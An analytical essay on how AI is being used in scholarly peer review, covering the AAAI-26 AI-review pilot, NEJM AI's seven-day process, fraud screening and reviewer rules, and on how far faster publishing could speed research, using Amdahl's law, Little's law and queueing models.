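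The system first converted each PDF into text that the model could read easily. The model, which Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5, then examined the paper in five stages:

1. story, or how the paper sets out its problem
2. presentation
3. evaluations, meaning whether the experiments support the claims
4. correctness of the mathematics and algorithms
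5. significance compared with earlier work

It could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then combined its findings into a draft, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and contradictions with the paper, and rewrote it. Another automatic check covered ethical problems, clues to the authors' identities and missing sections, and a person inspected the results. The team ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and reviewed the results by hand before processing the rest.

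All 22,977 reviews were ready in less than 24 hours. They cost less than $1 per paper, and OpenAI donated credits to cover this.

To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert one error into each of 783 copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%). The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, but the system left some of them out of the final review.

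Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human reviews. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Responding was voluntary, so enthusiasts and opponents may both be overrepresented, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated.

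The conference kept all its human reviewers and gave the AI no role in accepting or rejecting papers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The survey supports this caution. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI judged papers' novelty and importance poorly.

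AI scores would have been even riskier. Verma had six OpenAI models score 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the manuscripts, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds.

The AI review was added to the human reviews, so everybody had more to read. Some respondents complained that its length created extra work, and only 14% of committee members said it had changed their view of a paper. If the conference had instead dropped one human review per paper, it would have saved reviewers about 138,000 hours, at six hours per review. Decisions would still have come out in November unless the organisers had also shortened the calendar.

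Such a saving would depend on how many human reviews a paper needs, which the pilot did not test. Other conferences are also testing AI in peer review. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) lists a trial of AI-assisted reviewing this year at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference.

### Seven days at a medical journal

*NEJM AI*, a medical AI journal from the publisher of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, has made the clearest attempt to shorten time to decision. In November 2025 its editors described a process for reviewing selected papers within seven days, according to the newsletter Scalene (2025). Zimmer and Bousquet report that the editors weigh opinions from an associate editor, ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The human expert compares their view with the models'.

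The editor-in-chief, Isaac Kohane, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will write better reviews than a large majority of current reviewers, and that publishing will change completely within the decade.

Seven days is much shorter than the eight-week average for medical journals in the SciRev data, and close to the eight-day median at *Biology Open*. In both the seven-day process and the one at *Biology Open*, the editor doesn't have to search for willing reviewers after the manuscript arrives, which probably explains most of the speed.

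The *NEJM AI* figure has weaknesses as evidence. It is a limit the journal set for itself, and neither Scalene nor Zimmer and Bousquet report how long these papers actually took or how long the journal's other papers took. The editors also choose which papers qualify, and may well choose ones that are easy to judge quickly.

The process also moves work from outside reviewers to associate editors, which is manageable for a few selected papers. But *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology* receives about 500 manuscripts a year. If its editors desk-rejected half of them and spent six hours on each of the others, they would need 1,500 hours a year, close to a full-time job that somebody would have to pay for.

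A contributor to *Ask the Chefs* (2025), on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, proposed a test comparing three ways of handling manuscripts, from today's human process to one that AI agents run under human oversight. It would measure time to decision and the number of manuscripts processed. No journal appears to have published such a comparison.

Authors can also get AI reviews without going through a journal. openRxiv, the organisation that runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, offers reviews from the AI tool q.e.d in about 30 minutes. AiraXiv, a platform built around AI review, takes about 10 hours per report. This difference hardly matters when a journal takes weeks to decide. Fixing problems found by an AI review before submission may reduce later requests for changes, but authors still have to wait for the journal.

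| Deployment | What the AI did | Time the AI took | Human opinions | Time to decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2025 (Thakkar and colleagues) | Commented on 18,946 reviews | About 1 minute per review | All kept | Fixed by the calendar |
| AAAI-26 (Biswas and colleagues) | Wrote 22,977 reviews | Under 24 hours in total | All kept | Fixed by the calendar |
| *NEJM AI* (Zimmer and Bousquet) | Gave two of three opinions | Not given | One associate editor | Within 7 days for selected papers |
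| openRxiv | Reviews preprints | About 30 minutes | None | No decision involved |

### Before review starts

Publishers use AI more routinely to screen manuscripts for fraud. Zimmer and Bousquet report that Wiley, Elsevier, Frontiers and Springer Nature all have software for this. Such tools check for plagiarised or reworded text, manipulated images and AI-written prose. They also check the authors' publication history, retractions, affiliations and email addresses. Publishers keep the exact methods secret because paper mills adapt to methods they know about.

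Screening software saves work but also creates it. The software may warn an editor that a manuscript has a high risk of coming from a paper mill, but it gives little information to help the editor judge the warning. The editor then has to investigate or risk rejecting honest authors. Wiley employs nearly 30 people in its research integrity department.

The saving in reviewer invitations could still be large. Zimmer and Bousquet's journal rejects 10% to 15% of submissions, or about 50 to 75 manuscripts a year, for ethical concerns before any other assessment. Silverchair reports about nine invitations per manuscript. At that rate, sending all of these manuscripts to reviewers would take 450 to 675 invitations a year, though the journal would reject some of the manuscripts at the desk for other reasons.

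Software can take on other routine checks too. Roy Perlis, a journal editor, suggests in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor’s Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026) that AI could confirm whether researchers followed their analysis protocol. Perlis thinks the long wait for reviews slows science unnecessarily, but prefers that humans judge whether a study is innovative.

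AI could also help choose which editor handles a manuscript. At *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, managing editors match each submission to an associate editor by hand, and a poor match delays the review. *Artificial intelligence-aided assignment of journal submissions to associate editors* explores whether language models could do the matching. This approach targets coordination delay. The cervical cancer manuscript that Felisi submitted had no editor after 380 days. A model could have suggested one in seconds, but that editor would still have had to agree, and someone at the journal would have had to notice if they didn't.

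### What reviewers do and what the rules allow

Many reviewers already use AI without waiting for their journals to decide on it. More than half of the researchers in a recent survey of about 1,600, which Verma also cites, reported using AI when they review. Biswas and colleagues point out that some reviewers do so against explicit instructions. Thakkar and colleagues cite a much lower estimate, that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 used AI to help write their reviews. That estimate is older, comes from one conference, and covers only AI use in writing reviews, whereas the survey may include people who only asked a chatbot to explain a method.

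If AI has made these reviewers faster, journals would still wait almost as long for a report, because the hours of work are a small part of the wait.

Journals and conferences have different rules on AI in peer review. ICMJE allows reviewers at medical journals to use AI only with the journal's permission. In 2025, the computer-vision conference CVPR banned language models from every part of writing a review, including translation. Reviewers whose text looks AI-generated risk having their own submissions rejected. *Gen-Review* (2025) contrasts this ban with the policy at NeurIPS, which regulates AI use. ICLR now runs detection software on reviews and lets authors report any they suspect were written by AI.

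Publishers most readily cite confidentiality as their reason for restricting AI in peer review. Reviewers receive unpublished work in trust, and pasting it into a public chatbot sends it to an outside company. But CVPR also bans models that run on the reviewer's own computer and send nothing out, so confidentiality can't be the only concern. *Gen-Review* notes another, that the model's judgement may replace or steer the expert's. Editors invite specialists for their own opinions, and could ask a chatbot directly if they wanted its opinion.

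The remaining concern is accountability. United Nations University's *From Months to Days* argues that when AI-assisted review rejects good work or approves bad work, the editors who authorised the decision remain responsible. An editor can question a reviewer about a mistaken criticism and stop inviting one who makes too many, but can do neither when the reviewer has secretly copied the criticism from a model and can't defend it.

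Bans are hard to enforce at journals that keep reviews confidential. Chen and colleagues say that many venues rely on reviewers to regulate themselves and have few ways to detect misuse. A ban may therefore deter careful reviewers, who would have checked the AI's output, more than careless ones.

### The cost of checking

An article in *Science* argued in July 2026 that human checking of AI-generated papers makes publishing slower and more expensive. Consistent with this, *Organization Science* needed about twice as many senior editors to handle its extra submissions. Zimmer and Bousquet report that several journals have stopped accepting letters to the editor after a surge of letters that AI probably wrote. They also report that paper mills, which once employed people with PhDs to format their articles, now have AI write them. By their figures, paper mills account for about 2% of published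 articles, or some 60,000 a year. AI can also invent realistic datasets for these papers, and a fake dataset may take a reviewer far longer to expose than it took to make.

One reply is that journals could reduce the burden by formally allowing AI and requiring people to disclose its use. *The role of LLMs in academic reviewing*, from SIGOPS, a computing society for operating-systems researchers, proposes that reviewers use models the publisher hosts privately, so that manuscripts never reach an outside company. Reviewers would state what they used the model for, such as checking technical consistency. The system would also offer set prompts that others could audit, such as one for spot-checking equations.

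Disclosure would tell an editor which parts of a report came from a model, so the editor could spend less effort trying to detect AI text. It wouldn't help with paper mills, which have no reason to disclose honestly, and it wouldn't make AI output more accurate. The reviewers in the ChatGPT study knew which text the model had written, but verifying it still used up the time they had saved.

The time it takes to check an AI's output depends on the task. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a study's sample size differs between the abstract and a table, but can confirm that a paper contains no errors only by reading all of it. Scalene describes an AI tool that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. People who checked its findings confirmed 83% of them, but in a separate test it caught only 60% of the errors that researchers had planted. A reviewer could use such a tool to find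 problems they would otherwise have missed, but couldn't rely on it to skip any of the reading.

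## How much faster research could go: calculations and models

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a tenth of the program must run on a single processor, the program can never run more than ten times as fast. By the same reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, the months that a research project still spends at journals limit how much AI can speed it up.

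### One project

Suppose a project takes a total time T, and a new tool speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. That part shrinks from pT to pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1 / (1 − p).

A hypothetical laboratory project lasts four years (1,461 days) and spends the last 199 of them on publishing. The four years are an assumption, but 199 days is the median time from first version to publication for preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv. If a journal published the paper on the day it was ready, the project would take 1,262 days and be 1.16 times as fast. At today's pace of research, that is the largest speedup this project could get from faster publishing.

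If AI made everything except publishing ten times faster, that work would take 126 days instead of 1,262. Publishing would still take 199 days, so the project would take 325. It would be about 4.5 times as fast as before, and publishing would take up 61% of the time instead of 14%. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would be only 7.3 times as fast. Amodei hopes for a tenfold gain across biology, but a tenth of the project's four years is 146 days, which is less than publishing takes.

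The calculation gives the time for one project, while Amodei's forecast relies on running many at once. A laboratory with ten projects still finishes ten papers every four years even if each one waits 199 days at the end. The limit applies only when one project has to wait for another's publication. The calculation also treats the 199 days as fixed.

### Sorting the delay

Some journals report how long each stage of publication takes. PLOS ONE's *Journal Information* gives medians for each half-year from 2020 to mid-2023. In the first half of 2023, manuscripts waited a median of 17 days for an editor to reject them or send them to review, and 45 days for a first decision. Accepted papers took a median of 188 days to reach acceptance and then 10 to appear online. Roughly three-quarters of the time to acceptance therefore came after the typical first decision, although the comparison is loose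 because the two medians cover different sets of manuscripts.

PLOS's *Publication metrics* gives a median time to first decision of 32 days for *PLOS ONE* in 2025, 13 fewer than in early 2023. The median time to publication, however, rose from 204 to 209 days. Quick rejections may explain part of the faster first decision, since desk rejections had already risen from 22% to 31% of submissions by early 2023.

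PLOS's *Editorial and Peer Review Process* gives authors 45 days for a revision, major or minor, which leaves little time for new animal experiments. Production time differs widely between publishers. According to the Royal Society's *Publishing times*, the median time from final decision to online publication in 2025 ranged from 32 to 70 days at its six journals.

Rejections can add much more time. *On a Slow Boat to Publication* (2025), an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, compares two papers by the same doctors. In 2003, during the SARS outbreak, they published a study of patients in Toronto 30 days after starting work on it. A recent paper of theirs took 243 days and was rejected four times.

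| Stage | Length | Main kind of time | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editor's first check | 12–22 days at PLOS ONE, 2020–2023 | Queueing, coordination | *Biology Open* cut desk rejections from 7 days to 2, though no fee or contract applied to them |
| Search for reviewers | About 18 days per reviewer | Coordination | Silverchair's counts, in which 78 of 100 invitations fail |
| Writing reports | 2–4 weeks | Coordination, with about 6 hours of cognitive work | Economics referees given 17 fewer days wrote reports just as long |
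| Revising text and analysis | 38 days in medicine | Cognitive work, coordination among co-authors | 60% of medical authors on SciRev finished within a month |
| New experiments | Up to 90 days allowed at *Biology Open* | Physical work | Weak, because no survey separates experiments from rewriting |
| Moving to another journal | 243 days with four rejections, for one paper | Coordination | Each journal finds its own editor and reviewers |
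| Production | 10 days at PLOS ONE, 32–70 at the Royal Society | Queueing | Petrou's estimate of a growing production backlog at *PLOS ONE* |

### What an AI reviewer would remove

AI could shorten publication by more than the small amount of cognitive work in the table suggests. A journal that accepted AI reviews in place of human ones would save the hours spent reading, and also the time spent finding reviewers and waiting for their reports, because an AI reviewer doesn't decline invitations or miss deadlines.

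*Biology Open* gives an idea of how much time that is, because its contracted reviewers were almost as available as software would be. Manuscripts reached a first decision in 5.5 working days instead of 37.7, which saved about 32 working days, or 45 calendar days. The same saving would cut the 199 days to 154. If a first journal rejects the paper after review and both journals work this way, the saving doubles and 109 days remain. The table gives the speed-up of the four-year project in each case.

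| Rest of the project | Publishing takes 199 days | 154 days | 109 days | No time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now (1,262 days) | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Twice as fast | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as fast | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 11.6 |

The 45 days are probably an overestimate, since the median for the whole journal fell by only 31 days. An AI reviewer would also save some of the 5.5 working days needed with contracted reviewers, but not all, because that time includes the editor's reading and decision.

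Most of the gain disappears if the journal keeps one human reviewer. An editor who looks for two reviewers at the same time must wait for the slower search. On Silverchair's figures, if 22% of invitations succeed and each failure adds about five days, one search takes about 18 days and the slower of two takes about 29. Replacing one of the two reviewers with AI saves around ten days of searching, plus a little more time at the end because only one report can be late.

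So a large time saving requires papers that no outside expert has reviewed. The obstacle then is readers' trust, and nobody has measured how much clinicians would trust such a paper. The junior doctors surveyed about peer review cared most that somebody had checked the research was sound. A good AI review might provide that check, but they weren't asked whether they would accept one done by software.

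People also remain responsible for the decision, but this takes little time. *Biology Open*'s editors still read the reports and made every decision within the 5.5 days. New experiments are harder to shorten, and AI reviewers might even lengthen them. In Kim and colleagues' study, the second most common complaint about AI reviews was that their demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. An editor who passed such demands on to the kidney laboratory could add another three months of mouse work.

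### Little's law and the reviewers' load

The sums so far ignore other manuscripts. A result that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961 connects the delay of one manuscript to the number in the system. In any process that is neither growing nor shrinking, the average number of items inside equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item stays:

items inside = arrivals per day × days inside

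In a blog post about two years into the pandemic, PLOS ONE reported around 100 submissions a day. The median time to a final decision was 118 days in the first half of 2022. By Little's law, the journal must then have had roughly 11,800 manuscripts in hand, though the law requires the mean time, which is probably higher than the median. The journal accepted about 48% of the submissions it received in late 2021, or 48 a day, which is close to the 50 a day implied by Petrou's separate estimate of the queue.

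When manuscripts arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the backlog grows every day. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a computer science journal, may be close to this. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, reports that the journal used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19, a rise from about 8 a day to 26. If its reviewers still finished only 8 a day, the backlog would grow by more than 6,000 manuscripts a year.

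Editors can prevent this by rejecting more papers before review. In *Claude Code 32*, the economist Scott Cunningham calculates how many. In his example, editors receive 100 submissions, reject 50 without review and send 50 to referees. If submissions double to 200 and the referees can still take only 50, editors must reject 150, or 75%. If submissions rise fivefold, they must reject 90%. Cunningham treats this as accounting rather than prediction, since the percentages follow from holding the referees' load fixed.

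Records from ScholarOne allow a rough test of whether editors are rejecting enough papers without review. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports that between 2022 and 2025 decisions on submissions rose by 43% and desk rejections by 72%. Editors were therefore desk-rejecting a larger share of papers, as Cunningham's arithmetic requires, but probably not a large enough share to keep the number going to reviewers level. That would have required desk rejections to make up about 60% of decisions already in 2022. Journals made 1.69 desk rejections for each acceptance that year, so a 60% share would leave an implausibly small remainder, under 5% of decisions, for papers rejected after review. If the share was 40% to 50%, the number of papers going to reviewers rose by 14% to 24%. Submissions have since grown by a third in one year, and at that rate they would double in about two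 and a half years.

Cunningham proposes giving editors a language model's report on each new manuscript, which would cut their first look from 30 minutes to five. An editor who now spends 50 hours on 100 submissions could then get through 200 in about 17 hours. But Cunningham expects rejection decisions to become harder, because AI removes the bad writing and formatting that used to let editors turn papers down quickly.

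### Near full capacity

In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (*Management Science*, 2026), Bhargava, Bana and colleagues model what happens as a journal approaches its limit. If reviewers can handle µ manuscripts a week and λ arrive, the average response time is 1 / (µ − λ) weeks. If µ is 20, the average response takes half a week with 18 arrivals a week, one week with 19, and ten weeks with 19.9. They call this sharp rise in delay the capacity cliff. Submissions to *Management Science* rose by 22% in 2025.

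Taken literally, the formula doesn't fit a large journal. For *PLOS ONE* to take 118 days with 100 submissions a day, it would have to run at 99.99% of capacity, and one more submission a day would make its queue grow without limit. Its actual time to a final decision rose from 83 days in early 2020 to 118 in early 2022, then fell to 87 in early 2023. The formula treats all reviewers as a single desk that handles one manuscript after another, but at a real journal thousands of manuscripts wait for different people at the same time. Bhargava and colleagues say they model reviewers' time, not calendar delay.

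The journal's explanation was that submissions had outgrown the capacity of its editorial board. The board had nearly 10,000 academic editors, or about one for every four submissions a year, so the shortage must have been in particular subjects. The journal's remedies were consistent with this. It recruited more than 600 editors, especially in the subjects with the most submissions, and tried out a better algorithm for matching manuscripts to editors.

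Similar arithmetic weakens the claim in Hahnel's *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?* that, after a tenfold rise in publications, researchers could not supply enough reviews even if they did nothing else. Hahnel estimates a need for 200 to 300 million reviews a year and counts about 20 million active researchers. Each would have to write 10 to 15 reviews a year, which at six hours per review would take 60 to 90 hours. That is far more than most now do, but nowhere near a full-time job.

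Bhargava and colleagues mainly use their model to ask whether AI could replace a human reviewer without making decisions less accurate. In their proposal, the journal provides an AI review of every submission, the authors respond to it, and human reviewers see both. They compare three human reviewers without AI to two with it, keeping total human time the same, so each of the two has 50% more time. If the two give the AI review a fifth of the weight in their judgement, the editor's error is slightly smaller than with three reviewers (a variance of 0.463 against 0.476), even though the AI's assessments are less accurate than any of the humans'.

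The weight matters a great deal, because all the reviewers read the same AI report and share its mistakes. Putting a weight of one half into the same formula raises the variance to 0.65, clearly worse than three people working alone. The model has no data behind it yet, and the authors' reply to the AI would add days before human review begins. (The paper's own history is typical. *Management Science* received it on 14 January 2026, accepted it after 130 days and published it 75 days later.)

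Other models suggest that overloaded journals judge papers less accurately as well as more slowly. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) describes a loop in which careless review encourages authors to submit weak papers, which then use up more reviewers. *AI and Publication Commons* reaches a similar result for top journals when AI makes submitting easier. In Hakobyan's (2026) model, reviewers can also use AI to produce plausible reports without effort, and their effort collapses suddenly once AI passes a certain level of capability. Jiang (2025) simulated business journals and found that early adopters of AI gain at first, until the extra load lowers acceptance rates for everyone. These results are theoretical, and reality could differ if editors change their rules in time.

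The economist Joshua Gans, who has spent a year trying to write papers faster with AI, expects journals to adapt. He argues that experienced editors can still recognise a paper with little human thought in it, and that journals will raise their standards as routine analysis gets easier. Authors will then spend the time they save on other parts of the work, so a paper will take as long as it does now. If Gans is right, journals won't be overwhelmed by submissions, but the tenfold speed-up in the table won't happen either.

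### Who waits for publication

Project planners call a step critical if speeding it up or delaying it changes the project's finishing date. Publication is not critical to the kidney laboratory's next experiment, which can start on the day the laboratory has its results. Another laboratory has to hear of the results first, but a preprint is enough for that. For readers who accept an unreviewed version, a preprint posted at submission saves the whole 199 days, more than four times what contracted reviewers saved at *Biology Open*.

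How much faster publication would speed up research depends on the field. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of earlier research, cites a median of about five and a half months between a bioRxiv preprint and its journal article, and an average of 16.3 months in three branches of mathematics. For preprints on COVID-19 treatments and prevention, the delay was about two months. In economics, according to *The present and future of peer review*, researchers cite working papers and even count them in promotion decisions, so slow journals delay research very little.

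Most biomedical articles are still published without a preprint. *Altmetric Attention Scores and Citations of Published Research With or Without Preprints* covers 5,739 research articles that 25 leading journals published in 2022. Only 7.4% had a preprint, and the share was 3.8% among articles unrelated to COVID-19. More recently, PLOS found higher shares, with preprints for 20% of the articles it published in 2025 and for 23% of a comparison group. *How timely open research communication and open evaluation bolster research integrity* (Corker, 2026) puts bioRxiv's intake at more than 4,500 papers a month, or about 54,000 a year. That is about 5% of the 1.1 million articles MEDLINE indexed in 2015, though medRxiv and other servers add to the total.

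Some decisions wait for journal publication even when a preprint exists. This is changing fastest in grants and fellowships. *Staying ahead of the curve* reports that the European and Australian research councils consider preprints when they evaluate applicants. Since 2022 the European organisation EMBO has accepted refereed preprints as a qualification for its postdoctoral fellowships, and some funders require grantees to post preprints. Hiring and promotion in medicine are more conservative. *Awareness, Experiences, and Attitudes Toward Preprints Among Medical Academics*, a study from Türkiye, reports that evaluation systems there still emphasise peer-reviewed articles, and that some doctors hesitate to post preprints partly because promotion committees may give no credit for them.

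Clinical guidelines usually rest on systematic reviews of published studies, so a trial's results can be delayed twice, first until a journal publishes them and then until the next review includes them. But when the need is great, guidelines can change before a journal publishes the results. Results of the British trial RECOVERY, announced in June 2020, showed that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients on oxygen. Britain's health service adopted the drug on the day of the announcement, a month before the journal article appeared. Drug regulators depend least on journals, because companies send them the trial data directly.

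Publication, then, is often on the critical path for a young researcher seeking a permanent post, but mostly not for a drug company seeking approval. Some reformers want to stop it from holding anyone up. *Don’t Build a Better Fax Machine* (2026), a reply to Bhargava and colleagues, proposes that journals publish every submission at once and let the community criticise it afterwards, with AI helping readers choose. Corker, who directs the preprint advocacy group ASAPbio, also wants publication first and evaluation second. This would end the delay for readers, but a hiring committee would still have to wait for someone to evaluate the work. It is doubtful that the evaluation would follow, since *The present and future of peer review* notes that many preprints attract no attention or feedback.

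### Proofs that a computer can check

In a few fields, software can do part of a reviewer's job. In November 2023 the mathematicians Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of Marton's conjecture, which concerns sets that are nearly closed under addition. Tao and a group of volunteers then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. They finished in about three weeks, by early December. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper in 2025.

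Other mathematicians could therefore rely on the result more than a year before the journal published it. The computer could check the proof only after people had translated every step into Lean, and most papers would not attract volunteers for that.

A computer can confirm that a proof's conclusion follows, but a reviewer still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result matters. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it with a very long computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. The mathematician William Thurston thought that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few doubted that it was.

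Biology has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can confirm that the mice in an experiment received the drug. Software could rerun the statistics if authors supplied their data and code, but most don't. PLOS found data in a public repository for 33% of its 2025 articles and 23% of articles in a comparison group. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data, and 93% of those authors did not.

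### Blekhman, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to the whole of biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman also lists delays that AI barely shortens, such as ethics approvals, recruiting patients and breeding mice. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. If the four-year project also includes a 15-month wait for funding, making everything except funding and publishing ten times faster makes the whole project only about 2.5 times as fast. Publishing then causes less than a third of the remaining waiting.

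The 5% is an assumption, and besides reading, AI now analyses data and writes code and text, work that took eight months per paper at the HALT-C trial. AI might also save time by choosing better experiments, so that a laboratory skips a year of work that would have failed. Amdahl's law covers this only if researchers know in advance which steps a project needs, and in biology that is often what they are trying to find out.

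Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The speed came from an on-site animal facility, protocols approved beforehand and veterinarians on standby, much as *Biology Open* got faster by signing up reviewers in advance. Blekhman takes this as proof that institutions are the bottleneck, and expects large gains once they change. But AI also gives institutions more reason to change. Cutting publication time from 199 days to 154 would make the four-year project 3% faster today. If AI had already sped up everything else tenfold, the same cut would make it 16% faster.

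Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster publishing would be progress. The number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while measures of scientific progress stayed flat or fell. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%. One explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers, so when too many new ones appear, they fall back on work that is already famous. Producing papers faster would then be like adding lanes to a road whose traffic is waiting at a toll booth. They also note that reviewers rarely check code, and that misuse of machine learning had caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before chatbots arrived.

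The evidence that science has slowed is weaker than the evidence that the number of papers has surged. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that each measure of the slowdown has flaws. By one of them, AlphaFold, the protein-structure system whose developers shared a Nobel Prize, is not disruptive. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that new ideas are getting harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because new tools keep opening new fields. If it were true, though, science would need more research labour, which AI could supply.

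One reader of the essay objected that it judges the language models of July 2025, while Amodei and others are predicting what much more capable systems will do. This objection applies especially to the argument about attention, since a model that reads every paper does not have to rely on the famous ones. So far, the evidence points against the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of six fields, which found that papers using AI were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones.
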